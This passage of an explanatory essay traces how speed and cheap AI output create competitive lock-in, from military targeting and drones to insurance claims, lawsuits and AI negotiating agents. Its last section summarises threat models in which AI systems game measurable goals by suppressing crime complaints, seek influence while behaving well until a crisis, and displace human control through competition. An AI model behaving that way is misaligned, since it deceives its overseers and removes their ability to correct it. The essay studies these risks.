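Patriot also destroyed nine Iraqi missiles, according to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*, so two of its 11 engagements, or 18 percent, were against friendly aircraft. But allied aircraft flew 41,000 sorties past some 60 batteries, and a Pentagon advisory board that Scharre cites put the number of opportunities for mistaken identification in the millions. If there were only one million, the two fatal errors would amount to a rate of one in 500,000. As with bank fraud alarms,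 a tiny error rate matters when nearly everything the system detects is harmless.

### When the Army went back to asking permission

After the second accident the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's use, forbade the batteries to fire without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive before such approval can be given, and Hawley writes that the decision in effect took Patriot "out of the fight". The order returned the Army's firing decisions to human speed in the middle of a war, but Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to stop, so nobody learned how much harm the restriction would have done.

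Most of the errors in 2003 had little to do with the enemy's speed. Loading the codes, narrowing the definition of a hostile missile and fitting a warning light in the Tornado would not have delayed firing. The Pentagon's advisers noted that the identification system had already performed badly in training exercises. *Machine Failing* (2024) traces the Patriot deaths to the way the military acquired and developed the software. It finds the same pattern in an earlier disaster, when the cruiser USS Vincennes, which had the Aegis system, shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people.

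The Army was locked into the automatic mode. Even Hawley, a critic, thinks it is needed against a large salvo of ballistic missiles, which would overwhelm people who had to approve each shot. He wants crews to have more training and to make a habit of doubting the machine. But supervising is hard, and a general asked the laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

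Putting a person in charge of every shot does not prevent such accidents either. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) reports that Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three US F-15E fighters on 2 March 2026, during the American war with Iran, and that all six crew members survived. Early reports pointed to air defences, but AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* describes evidence that a fighter pilot fired the missiles.

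### Drones that lose their operators

In Ukraine, the main reason to make drones autonomous is jamming rather than speed. The pilot of a small attack drone steers by watching video from its camera. Radio carries the video to the pilot and the commands to the drone. A jammer drowns out the commands with noise on the same frequencies. Radio signals weaken with the square of distance, which favours the defender at the end of the flight. If the pilot is 10 km from the drone and a jammer as powerful as the pilot's transmitter is 100 metres from it, the noise reaching the drone is 10,000 times stronger than the commands.

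Terminal guidance lets a drone complete its attack despite jamming. The pilot picks a target on the screen while the control link still works, and software then keeps the target in the centre of the picture and steers the drone over the last few hundred metres without further commands. But the pilot can't call off the attack if a civilian car pulls up beside the target.

Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reported in March 2025 that this kind of autonomy raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. At the midpoints of those ranges, a unit would need fewer than one and a half drones for each hit instead of almost seven. The figures draw on accounts from people who build and use the drones and probably reflect favourable conditions, but even half the improvement would be useful.

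Some drones now automate more than the final stage of an attack. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service described a Russian drone, the V2U, that could search for and select targets by itself, using a small commercial computer. Ukraine's security service reported that software took over flying the drones that lost their signal during Ukraine's attack on Russian bomber bases that month.

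Controlling a drone through a fibre-optic cable also prevents jamming, and it keeps the pilot in control. Since 2024 both armies have used large numbers of drones that unwind a thin cable behind them as they fly. The pilot sees the target until the moment of impact, but the spool adds weight, the cable can snag or break, and its length limits the drone's range. Jamming therefore gives armies a reason to make drones autonomous but does not force them to, and they can compare the price of a cable with that of a guidance computer.

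### Twenty seconds a name

A ship's defenders have to respond before a missile hits, but people drawing up a list of people or buildings to attack face no such deadline unless a target is about to move. AI that helps to draw up these lists mainly increases the number of targets that can be processed, and commanders decide how much of the time it saves should go into checking them.

The best-known case is Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 published interviews with six intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that scored people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants. According to the officers, it marked as many as 37,000 people in the first weeks, and the army knew that about 10 percent of the system's choices were mistakes. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, mostly checking that the person was a man. The Israeli army disputed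 this account, saying that the system was a database for cross-checking intelligence and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

At 20 seconds each, checking 37,000 names takes 206 hours, or about five weeks' work for one person. Spending an hour on each name would take about 150 people working eight hours a day for a month. An army of Israel's size could find 150 analysts. If the officers' account is right, the reviews were short because of how many targets the army chose to hit and how soon, not because an incoming weapon left no time for longer ones.

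Researchers at Georgetown University reported in 2024 that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps had a similar goal, to make 1,000 good targeting decisions in an hour using the Maven system, which combines sensor data and suggests targets. In exercises, about 20 people did work that had taken some 2,000 in the Iraq war. If 20 people shared 1,000 decisions an hour equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

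Competition can still push planners to hurry. If the other side moves its launchers within minutes of firing, an army that takes hours to plan a strike will keep hitting empty fields. CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021) warns that the "arms race in speed" people usually associate with autonomous weapons could also develop between systems that only advise. This lock-in is weaker than the one on the Gravely, because a planner who takes ten more minutes may miss a target but will usually get another chance at it.

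### A flash war

Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, has made the best-known argument about what happens when both sides automate. In his 2018 *Foreign Policy* article "A Million Mistakes a Second", he compares the result to the sudden market crashes that trading programs have caused, and calls the military version a flash war.

Rival countries' armed forces already meet every day in disputed waters and along borders. If both sides sent autonomous drones there, neither could test how the two systems would interact, because each keeps its software secret. One drone might misread a manoeuvre and fire, the other side's drones might fire back, and the exchange could grow before anyone in either capital understood how it began. Regulators could require trading halts for everyone after the Flash Crash of 2010, but Scharre writes that in war "there is no arbiter to call 'time out'".

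In a hypothetical exchange where each side answers every shot with two, ten seconds later, one mistaken shot leads to a reply of 4,096 shots after two minutes. If each side answers only four shots in every five, the exchange dies out. A president who needs five minutes to telephone the other capital would be too late to prevent the first escalation, while the second exchange would be almost over by then. As with a computer worm, growth depends on whether each event causes more than one further event on average, which people determine when they write the rules for returning fire.

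CNAS adds reasons why machines might be worse than soldiers at keeping an incident small. A human officer can follow an instruction such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", but a program follows its rules even when they no longer make sense. A drone that has lost its radio link can't be recalled after a ceasefire. And a government fired on by a drone can't tell whether the other side's leaders intended the attack. Scharre (2016) points out that thousands of copies of a program can make the same mistake at once, while people tend to make different ones.

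Nobody has yet documented a flash war. An exchange of fire is also slower than one between trading programs, because drones take time to fly and launchers run out of ammunition. The flash-war argument seems stronger for cyberattacks and jamming, where a reply takes almost no resources and arrives at once. CNAS itself found talk of an AI arms race overblown in 2021, when military spending on AI was still modest. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that the risks may change as militaries gain experience with these systems.

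### The officer who waited

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet warning system indicated that five American nuclear missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, was supposed to report an attack, but he reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with only five missiles and reported a malfunction instead. The satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as missile launches.

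A review step like Petrov's protects against the machine's errors but takes time, which an enemy can exploit. If the missiles had been real, his report would have used up some of the few minutes Soviet leaders had to respond. The step was valuable because he knew something the system did not use and was willing to reject its warning. The Patriot crew in Kuwait had a minute to decide, little outside information and orders to trust the screen, so their approval slowed the system down without making it much safer.

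This suggests that whichever side keeps people in charge accepts a disadvantage that benefits everyone. But each side also gains when its adversary keeps people in charge. Americans had at least as much reason as Russians to welcome Petrov's doubts, since they would have been the targets of any retaliation. In the automation game described earlier, damaging accidents could remove a side's reason to automate first.

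CNAS bases its proposals on this shared interest. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline after the Cuban missile crisis, and in 1972 they agreed on rules for encounters between their ships, while still preparing to fight each other. But the shared interest is in avoiding a war that neither side wants. Once two countries are fighting deliberately, as Russia and Ukraine are, each wants the other's weapons to be slow mainly so that it can destroy them.

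### Rules about human control

American policy does not require a person to approve each attack. The Department of Defense directive reissued in January 2023 calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which a commander can exercise by choosing a mode in advance. Weapons must also keep to the time and area their operators intended, or else stop or request further instructions. The directive does not cover autonomous cyber weapons, which are among the fastest. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original 2012 version, has published an annotated edition of the directive.

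Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI regulation, wants independent certification before the military signs a contract. It argues that a system's design largely determines how much oversight is possible, so a rule that applies only to operators comes too late. The Patriot inquiries support this, since the crews could not change the criteria the software used to identify a missile.

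No treaty in force deals specifically with autonomous weapons, although the UN secretary-general called in 2023 for one by 2026. Governments have discussed the subject in Geneva since 2014 under a convention on conventional weapons. They gave an expert group until the convention's review conference in November 2026 to work out the elements of a possible agreement. The conference needed consensus, so one country could block a text everyone else supported. The UN General Assembly votes by majority, but its resolutions aren't binding. In November 2025, 156 countries backed one in favour of completing the work, and five, including the United States and Russia, voted against it.

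Presidents Trump and Xi also discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. By China's account, which Catherine Thorbecke cites in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Voice of America reported that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described an agreement that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Neither government put that agreement in a written statement. It sounds broader than the 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons. But being "involved" could mean approving each shot or switching on an automatic mode the day before.

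American air defences have long had to operate under "positive human control", but nobody clearly defined the term. In Hawley's experience, developers and commanders thought "a warm body" at the controls was enough to meet the requirement.

Even a precise rule would be hard to check. Satellites can count missile silos, but a Patriot battery looks the same in automatic and semi-automatic mode, and its crew can switch between them in seconds. Inspectors would need to see the software and the records of past engagements, but these would also show an enemy how to defeat the weapon. A weapon's reaction time gives only partial evidence. A response within a tenth of a second must have come from a machine, but one after ten seconds might have come from a person or from a program with a built-in delay. CNAS notes that a country that held back its own weapons because it trusted a code of conduct would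 be exposed if the other side cheated.

Outsiders can check limits on where a weapon goes more easily than limits on who decides. CNAS suggests areas that autonomous systems must not enter, and markings that show how autonomous a vehicle is. Markings can be false, but a drone inside a forbidden zone is visible on radar. India and China have a comparable rule against using firearms near their disputed border, and soldiers on both sides mostly followed it during the deadly clashes of 2020, fighting with clubs and stones.

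## AI against AI in paperwork, hiring and bargaining, 2023–2026

Most offices have days to deal with a medical bill, a job application or a lawsuit, whereas a warship's crew may have seconds to respond to a missile. The number of such documents used to stay manageable because a person had to write each one. Since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, language models have written passable applications, complaints and technical reports in seconds at almost no cost. People still take just as long to read them, so offices lack the capacity to process them all, as mail providers did with spam.

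A document is worth sending when

qV > c

where q is the chance that it succeeds, V what success is worth to the sender and c the cost of writing it. Suppose a thousand people each have a claim worth $500 with a 2 percent chance of success. The claim is worth $10 on average, so few of them will spend an evening on it. If software writes it for ten cents, all of them may send one. The office then has a thousand more documents to read and about twenty more valid claims to pay, to people who would otherwise have got nothing.

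An office can charge a fee, which raises c, or offer a smaller reward, which lowers V. It can also demand proof of identity and limit how much each person sends, stop accepting documents altogether, or automate the reading.

### Denials and appeals

American health insurers often require doctors to get approval before a treatment, a step known as prior authorization. Christina Slemp of the hospital group UNC Health said in a webinar held by HealthLeaders, a trade publication, that insurers had probably been a little ahead in automation and that hospitals were just catching up. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which 37 percent of large insurers used AI for prior authorization and 44 percent used it for deciding claims.

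Many insurers must have a medical professional review every denial, but the review can be a formality. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected over 300,000 payment requests in two months using a simple matching program, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. Mello and colleagues worry that an AI summary of the file gives the reviewer a preconceived answer.

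Insurers could have a person review every denial despite the volume of requests. Private Medicare plans received almost 50 million prior authorization requests in 2023 and denied about 3.2 million, according to KFF, a health research organisation. At twenty minutes each, reviewing all the requests would take over 10,000 people working 1,600 hours a year, but reviewing only the denials would take about 670. Most of these plans now have seven days to answer an ordinary request, which is enough time for a person to review it. Mello and colleagues recommend a similar division, in which AI approves straightforward requests and a professional assesses the harder ones without an AI summary.

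Doctors and patients appealed only about 12 percent of those denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed nearly 82 percent of the decisions they reconsidered. Software can now pick out promising cases and draft the appeal letters. If hospitals appealed every denial, insurers would receive more than eight times as many appeals.

Hospitals have also automated their billing. AI scribes turn a doctor's conversation with a patient into notes, and other software searches the notes for conditions that justify a higher payment. In *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026) examined hospital claims for Blue Cross and Blue Shield insurers. They compared diagnoses of anaemia from blood loss in women who had given birth with blood transfusions, a common treatment for it.

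| Hospitals | Anaemia, spring 2022 | Anaemia, early 2025 | Transfusions, 2022 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses rose by over 30% | 4.0% | 12.3% | 0.8%, 1.2% |
| All others | 7.9% | 8.2% | 1.1%, 1.1% |

Hospital costs per insured person rose by about 9 percent from 2023 to 2024. Wennberg and colleagues attribute roughly a fifth of that rise to more intensive medical coding without an increase in care.

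The evidence comes from the insurers' side and has gaps. A critic told HFMA, an association for hospital finance staff, that doctors often treat this anaemia with iron or just monitor it. The hospitals with the fastest growth also started well below the others, so some of the early increase may have corrected under-reporting. The researchers did not know which hospitals used AI, and earlier studies had found the same drift when people coded by hand. Stronger evidence comes from an audit at one hospital group, where fewer than 20 percent of the maternity cases checked met the clinical criteria for anaemia.

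The American Hospital Association replies in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) that patients are older and sicker. That may be true of hospital patients in general, but it can hardly explain why anaemia tripled among new mothers at some hospitals and barely changed at others.

At UCSF, a university hospital system in San Francisco, doctors who used AI scribes billed for 5.8 percent more work each week. They also saw 2.8 percent more patients, so about half of the increase came from extra visits. Insurers denied their claims no more often than those of other doctors.

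Many insurers have responded by paying for unusually expensive visits as if they were one level simpler, which cuts the payment by about $50 on average, according to Advisory Board (2026). The AHA complains that software often makes these reductions without anyone reading the medical record, and that insurers often reverse them on appeal. An appeal with an 80 percent chance of recovering $50 is worth $40. A hospital would not spend an hour of a clerk's time to recover that amount, but it would pay a dollar for software to write the appeal. The insurer's savings therefore last until hospitals automate their appeals, and then the insurer needs software to read them.

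Becker's *UnitedHealthcare CEO* reports that Tim Noel, the insurer's chief executive, expects the rise in billing to level off. He may be right, since a hospital can't bill for more conditions than its notes contain. But hospitals and insurers would still have to pay for the software, much as trading firms keep buying faster equipment to compete for the same profits. A hospital that went back to manual billing would lose income, and an insurer that stopped checking claims would pay out more. Neither needs to react within seconds, however. The government, which sets Medicare's payment rules, could also weaken the contest by paying less for diagnoses that lead to no treatment.

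### When cover letters cost nothing

Employers used software to filter CVs by keyword for many years before applicants could use language models to write them. Cover letters still helped employers judge applicants in those years, because people with little chance of getting a particular job were less likely to make the effort to write a letter for it.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, measured the value of this signal on Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short jobs. They used a language model to score how closely each application addressed the job. Employers were willing to pay considerably more for workers who sent tailored applications before language models became available, but not afterwards.

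Galdin and Silbert modeled the market and simulated what would happen if written applications revealed nothing about ability. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19 percent less often and the least able fifth 14 percent more often. This is the extreme case, and real applications may still contain some information about ability. The simulation shows that automation can harm a market even when employers have time to read every application carefully, because they would learn little from them.

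In June 2025 The New York Times reported that people were submitting 11,000 applications a minute through LinkedIn, 45 percent more than a year earlier. Some employers now use AI to conduct first interviews. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs in the Philippines to a human or an AI interviewer. Human recruiters made the hiring decisions. Applicants interviewed by AI received 12 percent more job offers, and 17 percent more of them were still in the job after a month. Automation improved the choice of workers in that trial, perhaps because an interview gathers information that a cover letter no longer provides.

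Automated screening can also lock applicants into using AI. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), Xu, Li and Jiang found that language models tended to choose CVs they had written over equally good ones written by people. In their simulations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60 percent more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own CVs.

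Other companies have charged applicants or checked who is applying. Google brought back some in-person interviews in 2025, and the freelance site Upwork has charged for most applications since 2019. A fee can partly replace the cover letter as a way to screen out unsuitable applicants. If a job is worth $200 to a worker and applying costs $2, applying is worthwhile only if the chance of getting the job is above 1 percent, so workers who know they are unsuitable stay away. But the decision to pay also depends on how confident workers are and how easily they can spare $2.

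### Courts that cannot turn people away

In American federal courts, litigants automated first. From 2005 to 2022, about 11 percent of civil cases not brought by prisoners involved someone without a lawyer. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) found that the share reached 16.8 percent in the year to September 2025. The number of such cases rose to 41,490, from an average of 23,210 before 2023.

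The increase came mostly in types of case that people had often handled without a lawyer before, such as civil rights complaints and foreclosures. The share barely changed where this had been rare, such as in patent disputes, which require expert witnesses and months of exchanging evidence. We would expect this pattern if AI made it easier to write a complaint but not to conduct a complex case.

The average case without a lawyer also creates more work. By spring 2025, courts recorded 23.3 filings, orders and other events in the first 180 days of such a case, up from 16.9. The number of cases also rose, so the total number of these events per court was 158 percent higher than before AI.

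Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that Shah and Levy attribute too much of the rise in filings to AI, because the rise began in 2021, household debt was growing, and in 2025 the federal government cut back the agencies that used to sue on people's behalf. Two figures in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) weaken the economic explanation. In 89 court districts, the share of cases without a lawyer stayed between 9.5 and 12.1 percent from 2005 to 2022, despite a severe financial crisis. Cases without a lawyer were also 62 percent higher in 2025 than in 2019, before the pandemic disrupted filing, while other cases were 3 percent lower. The cuts to federal agencies are harder to rule out, because they coincided with the largest annual jump.

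Georgetown Law also doubts that software can recognise AI-written legal text. The detector that Shah and Levy used flagged 18 percent of a sample of complaints from early 2026 but only one of 800 from before ChatGPT, so false alarms cannot explain the rise. The detector may well miss text that people have edited. The additional cases make up 44 percent of those filed without a lawyer in 2025, far more than the flagged share, so either the detector misses many AI-assisted complaints or AI is only part of the cause of the increase.

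AI has not made these plaintiffs more successful. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) compared freely written complaints that looked AI-written with others from the same period. The AI-like complaints cited more law, but courts dismissed 61.1 percent of them and 53.6 percent of the others. People with weak cases may be more likely to use AI, perhaps because lawyers have turned them down, so the difference doesn't show that AI hurt their chances.

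Federal courts cannot refuse cases, and only Congress can add judges. Filing costs $405, though people who can't afford it may apply for a waiver. So far the courts have neither automated their decisions nor visibly slowed down. About the same share of cases without a lawyer ends within 180 days as before the pandemic. The courts are absorbing the extra work, but Shah and Levy doubt that they can do so indefinitely with a nearly fixed number of judges.

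Australia's Fair Work Commission, which handles disputes over dismissal and pay, has changed its procedures. Its *General Manager statement* (2026) reports 44,039 applications in the ten months to April 2026, almost as many as in the whole previous year. The commission expects its workload to have grown by over 70 percent in three years. AI is only one cause, alongside several large cases and legal changes. But iTnews' *Fair Work Commission bogged down by AI filings* reports that when the commission's president, Justice Hatcher, tried ChatGPT, it produced a dismissal claim and a witness statement in under ten minutes and made up parts of the story. The Next Web's *Australia’s workplace tribunal says AI-assisted claims have helped drive a 70% workload* (2026) describes similar patterns at New Zealand's Tenancy Tribunal and Australia's financial complaints authority.

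Since 20 October 2026, anyone who uses generative AI to prepare a document for the commission has had to disclose it and confirm that a person has checked the contents. Lawyers and other professional representatives must also link to every case they cite. The commission can disregard a document that breaks these rules, order its sender to pay costs, or dismiss the case (Elachi, Kondilios and Bechara, *Mopping up AI Slop*, 2026).

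Checking takes time, so the rule restores some of the work that AI removed. The commission cannot tell whether anyone checked, but it can notice a citation to a nonexistent case. *New laws respond to FWC increased caseload* (Rose, 2026) reports that a bill introduced in June 2026 would let the commission decide some matters without a hearing and restrict people who repeatedly bring baseless claims.

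The commission is also automating some of its work, but not its decisions. It is developing a tool that looks for problems in workplace agreements before specialist staff review them and a commission member rules on them. It is also testing a method in which staff contact both sides of a dispute within about 14 days, explain the law and try to reach a settlement. Early results suggest that this ends many cases quickly, including some with no prospect of success.

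### Closing the door

A magazine is freer than a court to stop accepting submissions. In February 2023 the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* received about five times its usual number, many of them written by AI, and its editor, Neil Clarke, closed submissions. He reopened them the following month, after adding checks to the submission system. Closing for a few weeks did the magazine little harm, because a good story could wait or go to another magazine.

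The maintainers of curl, a program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices, could not easily ignore security reports. Since 2019 they had paid a bounty to people who reported flaws. Their lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in 2025 that AI had made it easy to send long, convincing reports of flaws that did not exist. The share of reports that described a real flaw had fallen from over 15 percent to fewer than 5 percent in 2025. Each report occupied three or four people for half an hour to three hours. If three people spend an hour each on every report, the work needed to find one real flaw rises from about 20 hours to about 60.

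The project first asked everyone to disclose whether they had used AI, and banned people who sent invented reports. At the end of January 2026 it stopped paying bounties, but it still accepted reports because attackers could exploit any flaw the maintainers refused to hear about.

In the spring Stenberg said that invented reports had almost disappeared, but that good ones, most of them found with AI, were arriving faster than ever. It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from ending the bounty, because models also got better at finding real flaws over the same months. False reports had only needed to be read, but the maintainers were now short of people to write fixes for real flaws, a problem PHP's volunteers also found later that year.

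A refundable deposit might have discouraged the invented reports without ending the reward. If the bounty is $500 and a careless sender has a 1 percent chance of being right, each report earns the sender $5 on average. If the sender must also put down a $10 deposit, which is lost when the report is wrong, each report loses them $4.90 on average. A researcher who is right half the time would still gain $245 on average. But some skilled researchers are teenagers or live in countries where paying a foreign deposit is difficult, so the project would lose some good reports too.

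Other open-source projects have asked for identity instead of money. In February 2026 the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto released Vouch, a tool that lets a project refuse contributions from strangers until a trusted member vouches for them. This limits the number of contributions because people need time to build trust, but it also makes it harder for a capable newcomer to get started.

### The first offer

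In all these contests, a document that arrives an hour late has about the same chance as one that arrives early. Timing may matter more in selling to customers' AI agents. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Microsoft researchers simulated a market in which 100 agents shopped for customers and 300 sold for businesses, such as restaurants and home-repair firms. A customer's agent received a request, for instance for particular dishes at a restaurant with certain amenities, then searched for businesses, exchanged messages with them, received offers and paid for one.

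When given a short list of suitable businesses, the best models chose almost as well as possible. They did worse when they had to search for themselves, and a longer list of results often led to worse purchases because most models contacted only a few businesses anyway. Every model strongly favoured the first offer it received. A business gained 10 to 30 times as much advantage from responding quickly as from offering better quality.

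If the first of two offers is ten times as likely to win as the second, it wins 91 percent of sales, and at thirty times it wins 97 percent. A restaurant owner who answers enquiries between courses would then lose nearly every customer to a competitor whose software answers at once, even if the owner's food were better and cheaper. Sellers would have to match software's response time to compete.

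The cause, however, is a flaw in the buyers' software. An agent that waited five minutes and compared all the offers would remove the reward for speed, much as a batch auction does on a stock exchange. Regulators would not have to impose the delay, because the customer gets a better deal by waiting. The models in the experiment are also more than a year old, and newer ones may compare offers more carefully.

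### Repricing by the hour

Online shops already compete in how often they change prices, but the slow ones have survived. Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, recorded hourly prices at the five largest online sellers of allergy medicines. Two could change a price within an hour, one changed prices daily, and two did so only early on Sunday mornings. For the same products, the daily seller charged about 10 percent more than the fastest one, and the weekly sellers charged about 30 percent more.

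An example with invented numbers shows why a slower shop might charge more. Two shops sell the same medicine, which costs them nothing to supply. If a shop charges p pounds a box and its rival charges r, it sells 12 − 2p + r thousand boxes. When both set prices at the same time, each does best at £4. Now suppose one shop sets its price on Sunday and the other responds within the hour. The fast shop's most profitable response to a price of r is 3 + r/4, so it charges that. The slow shop knows that its rival will immediately follow a price cut with one of its own, leaving it with few extra customers, so it sets a price above £4.

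| | Price | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both set prices at the same time | £4.00 | £32,000 each |
| Slow shop | £4.29 | £32,143 |
| Fast shop | £4.07 | £33,153 |

Both shops earn more than they would at equal speed, though the fast one gains more. Neither has a reason to match the other's speed, so one stays fast and the other slow. Traders, by contrast, had to catch up or lose money when they fell behind by a millionth of a second. Using a version of the model fitted to the five real sellers, Brown and MacKay estimate that the pricing software raises average prices by 5 percent. Differences in delivery or customer loyalty may explain part of the 30 percent gap.

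Automatic pricing can still go wrong when nobody watches it. In 2011, two booksellers' programs on Amazon based their prices on each other's. One charged 0.9983 times its rival's price, and the rival charged 1.270589 times the first seller's. Each round raised the prices by about 27 percent, and a book about flies reached nearly $24 million. A price starting at $100 would take about 52 rounds to get that high.

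### Stronger and weaker negotiators

When agents bargain with each other, the quality of the model matters more than its speed. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), Zhu, Sun and colleagues had nine models haggle over real products, from electronics to houses, for up to 30 rounds. The seller's agent knew the wholesale cost, and the buyer's agent had a budget.

The seller's model affected the discount more than the buyer's did. When GPT-3.5, the weakest model, was the buyer, the average discount varied by 14.9 percentage points depending on which model was selling. When GPT-3.5 was the seller, it varied by only 2.6 points between buyers. Some agents spent more than their budget, paid more than the retail price or sold below cost. Buyers' agents with plenty of money settled sooner, although their instructions were always to get the lowest price. All nine models are now old, so their particular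 mistakes are less informative than the gap between strong and weak models.

That gap also appeared in a market with real goods. For Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees each received $100 and let an AI agent trade belongings for them for a week without consulting them. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods. In parallel versions of the market, the researchers secretly gave some people Claude Opus 4.5 and others the smaller Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, with an average price of about $20. Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold the same one to the same buyer for $38.

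People with the weaker agent hardly noticed. They rated their deals as fair as everyone else rated theirs, and of the 28 people who had Haiku in one version and Opus in another, 11 preferred Haiku's results. People losing money through a worse agent may therefore see no reason to replace it, which would slow this race. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no measurable difference.

Better models can also take longer. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) simulated talks between companies in a supply chain. The strongest models achieved 98.9 percent of the possible joint profit in an average of 3.25 rounds, while the weakest achieved 91.0 percent in 2.75. Most of the lost profit came from deals on poor terms, and only about a quarter came from failed negotiations. The ranking changed when the researchers made each extra round costly, because this rewarded quick agreement.

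None of these three experiments matched agents against human negotiators. They suggest that a company may need a good model to bargain with other companies' models, but they can't show that it would do worse by sending an experienced buyer instead.

### When a slow contest becomes a fast one

Writing that is easy to produce floods an office only if sending it is worthwhile even with a small chance of success and somebody has to examine what arrives. If arriving first brings an advantage, the contest becomes one of speed too.

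| Contest | Cheap to send in volume | Receiver can refuse to look | First to arrive wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health claims and appeals | Yes | No | No |
| Simple federal lawsuits | Yes | No | No |
| Job applications | Yes | Yes | Sometimes |
| Bug reports with a bounty | Yes | At some risk | Usually |
| Offers to AI shoppers | Yes | Yes | Yes, in Microsoft's test |
| Patent lawsuits | No | No | No |

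The receiver often decides whether being first matters. An employer who reads applications in order and stops after the first hundred gives people a reason to apply by machine within minutes. If the employer instead keeps the advertisement open for a week and then reads the applications in random order, someone who takes three days to apply has the same chance of being read as someone who applies at once. The employer still has too many applications to read.

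Bounty programmes usually pay only the first person to report a flaw. That mattered less when two people rarely found the same flaw in the same month. Now many researchers search with similar models, so a few hours can decide who gets the money. Calif and OpenAI, for example, searched this way and reported the same PHP flaw on the same day. Sharing the bounty among everyone who reports a flaw within a week would give researchers time to check their findings.

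Some contests meet none of the conditions. A trade union and an employer that negotiate pay every two years have only each other to deal with, so neither gains by sending a thousand offers. Both may use AI to draft proposals and estimate their cost, and the side with the weaker model may accept slightly worse terms. But either side can spend a week discussing an offer with its members or board, and the offer will normally still be open afterward.

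## Whether aligned AI would let people take control back, 2019–2026

A share trader or warship captain who stopped using AI would lose far more than a trade union that bargains with an employer every two years, because the trader and the captain face machines that act faster than people can. Some researchers fear that competition could put most of society in the same position as the trader and the captain, even if AI systems keep obeying people.

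1. Each AI system does what its principal asks, the principal being the person or organisation it acts for.
2. Each principal wants its own side to win, or at least not to lose.
3. A principal who switches the AI off, or slows it to a pace people can follow, loses to rivals who don't.
4. Nobody can make all the rivals slow down together.
5. Each principal therefore keeps the AI running, and people have control on paper that they cannot use.
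6. If this happens in enough of the economy and the state, people lose their influence over society as a whole.

The evidence for these claims is uneven.

| Claim | Support so far |
|---|---|
| AI does what its principal asks | An assumption, which today's models meet only in part |
| Principals want to win | Everyday experience of firms and armies |
| Slowing down alone means losing | Strong for share trading, fast worms and missiles, weak for most office work |
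| Nobody can slow everyone down | True of criminals and, so far, of rival armies, but false of exchanges and banks under one regulator |
| People cannot use their control | Follows wherever the claims above hold |
| People lose influence over society | Conjecture |

An engineer can find out whether an off switch works by pressing it. How much a side loses by pressing it depends on what its opponents do, and a better switch does not reduce that loss. In the automation game described earlier, with the same switch, a side that returns to manual work alone sees its payoff drop from 7 to 2, while two sides that return together each see theirs rise from 7 to 10.

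Switching AI off can also become more disruptive over time. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect firms and workers to stop investing in skills that AI seems likely to take over. If a bank has 200 people who can review payments when it installs its software, but only 20 ten years later, it can still switch the software off, but it can handle only a tenth as many payments by hand.

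### How competition enters the argument

The researcher Paul Christiano calls an AI system intent-aligned if it tries to do what its operator wants. His *What failure looks like* (2019) describes systems that don't. People train some of them on goals that are easy to measure, so a police force's AI learns to reduce complaints about crime, partly by suppressing them. Others seek influence for themselves and behave well only until a crisis lets them stop.

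Competition helps explain why nobody halts this. Christiano expects that some states will try to slow down and will "rapidly fall behind economically and militarily". He does not claim in the essay that obedient AI would lead to the same end. On the podcast AXRP in 2021, he guessed that the risk of failing to align AI makes the future 10 or 20 percent worse in expectation, which made it one of the worst problems he knew of.

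Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, focused on competition in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In the main story, companies adopt software that manages staff better than people do, and firms that keep human managers fall behind. The most automated firms trade mainly with one another and stop using banks because waiting for people takes too long. In one version, countries with strict rules lose business to countries with loose ones, and governments find that they could shut the firms down only through civil war. Eventually the firms use up the farmland, water and air that people need.

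Critch retells the story with variations, such as engineers losing their jobs before managers do, or the banks automating and staying in business. The ending is the same each time because competition keeps removing whatever is slowest. Critch compares this to a group of people walking to a restaurant, who will get there no matter who is in front. Repairing one company's AI would do little to change the outcome, just as distracting one walker would do little to stop the group.

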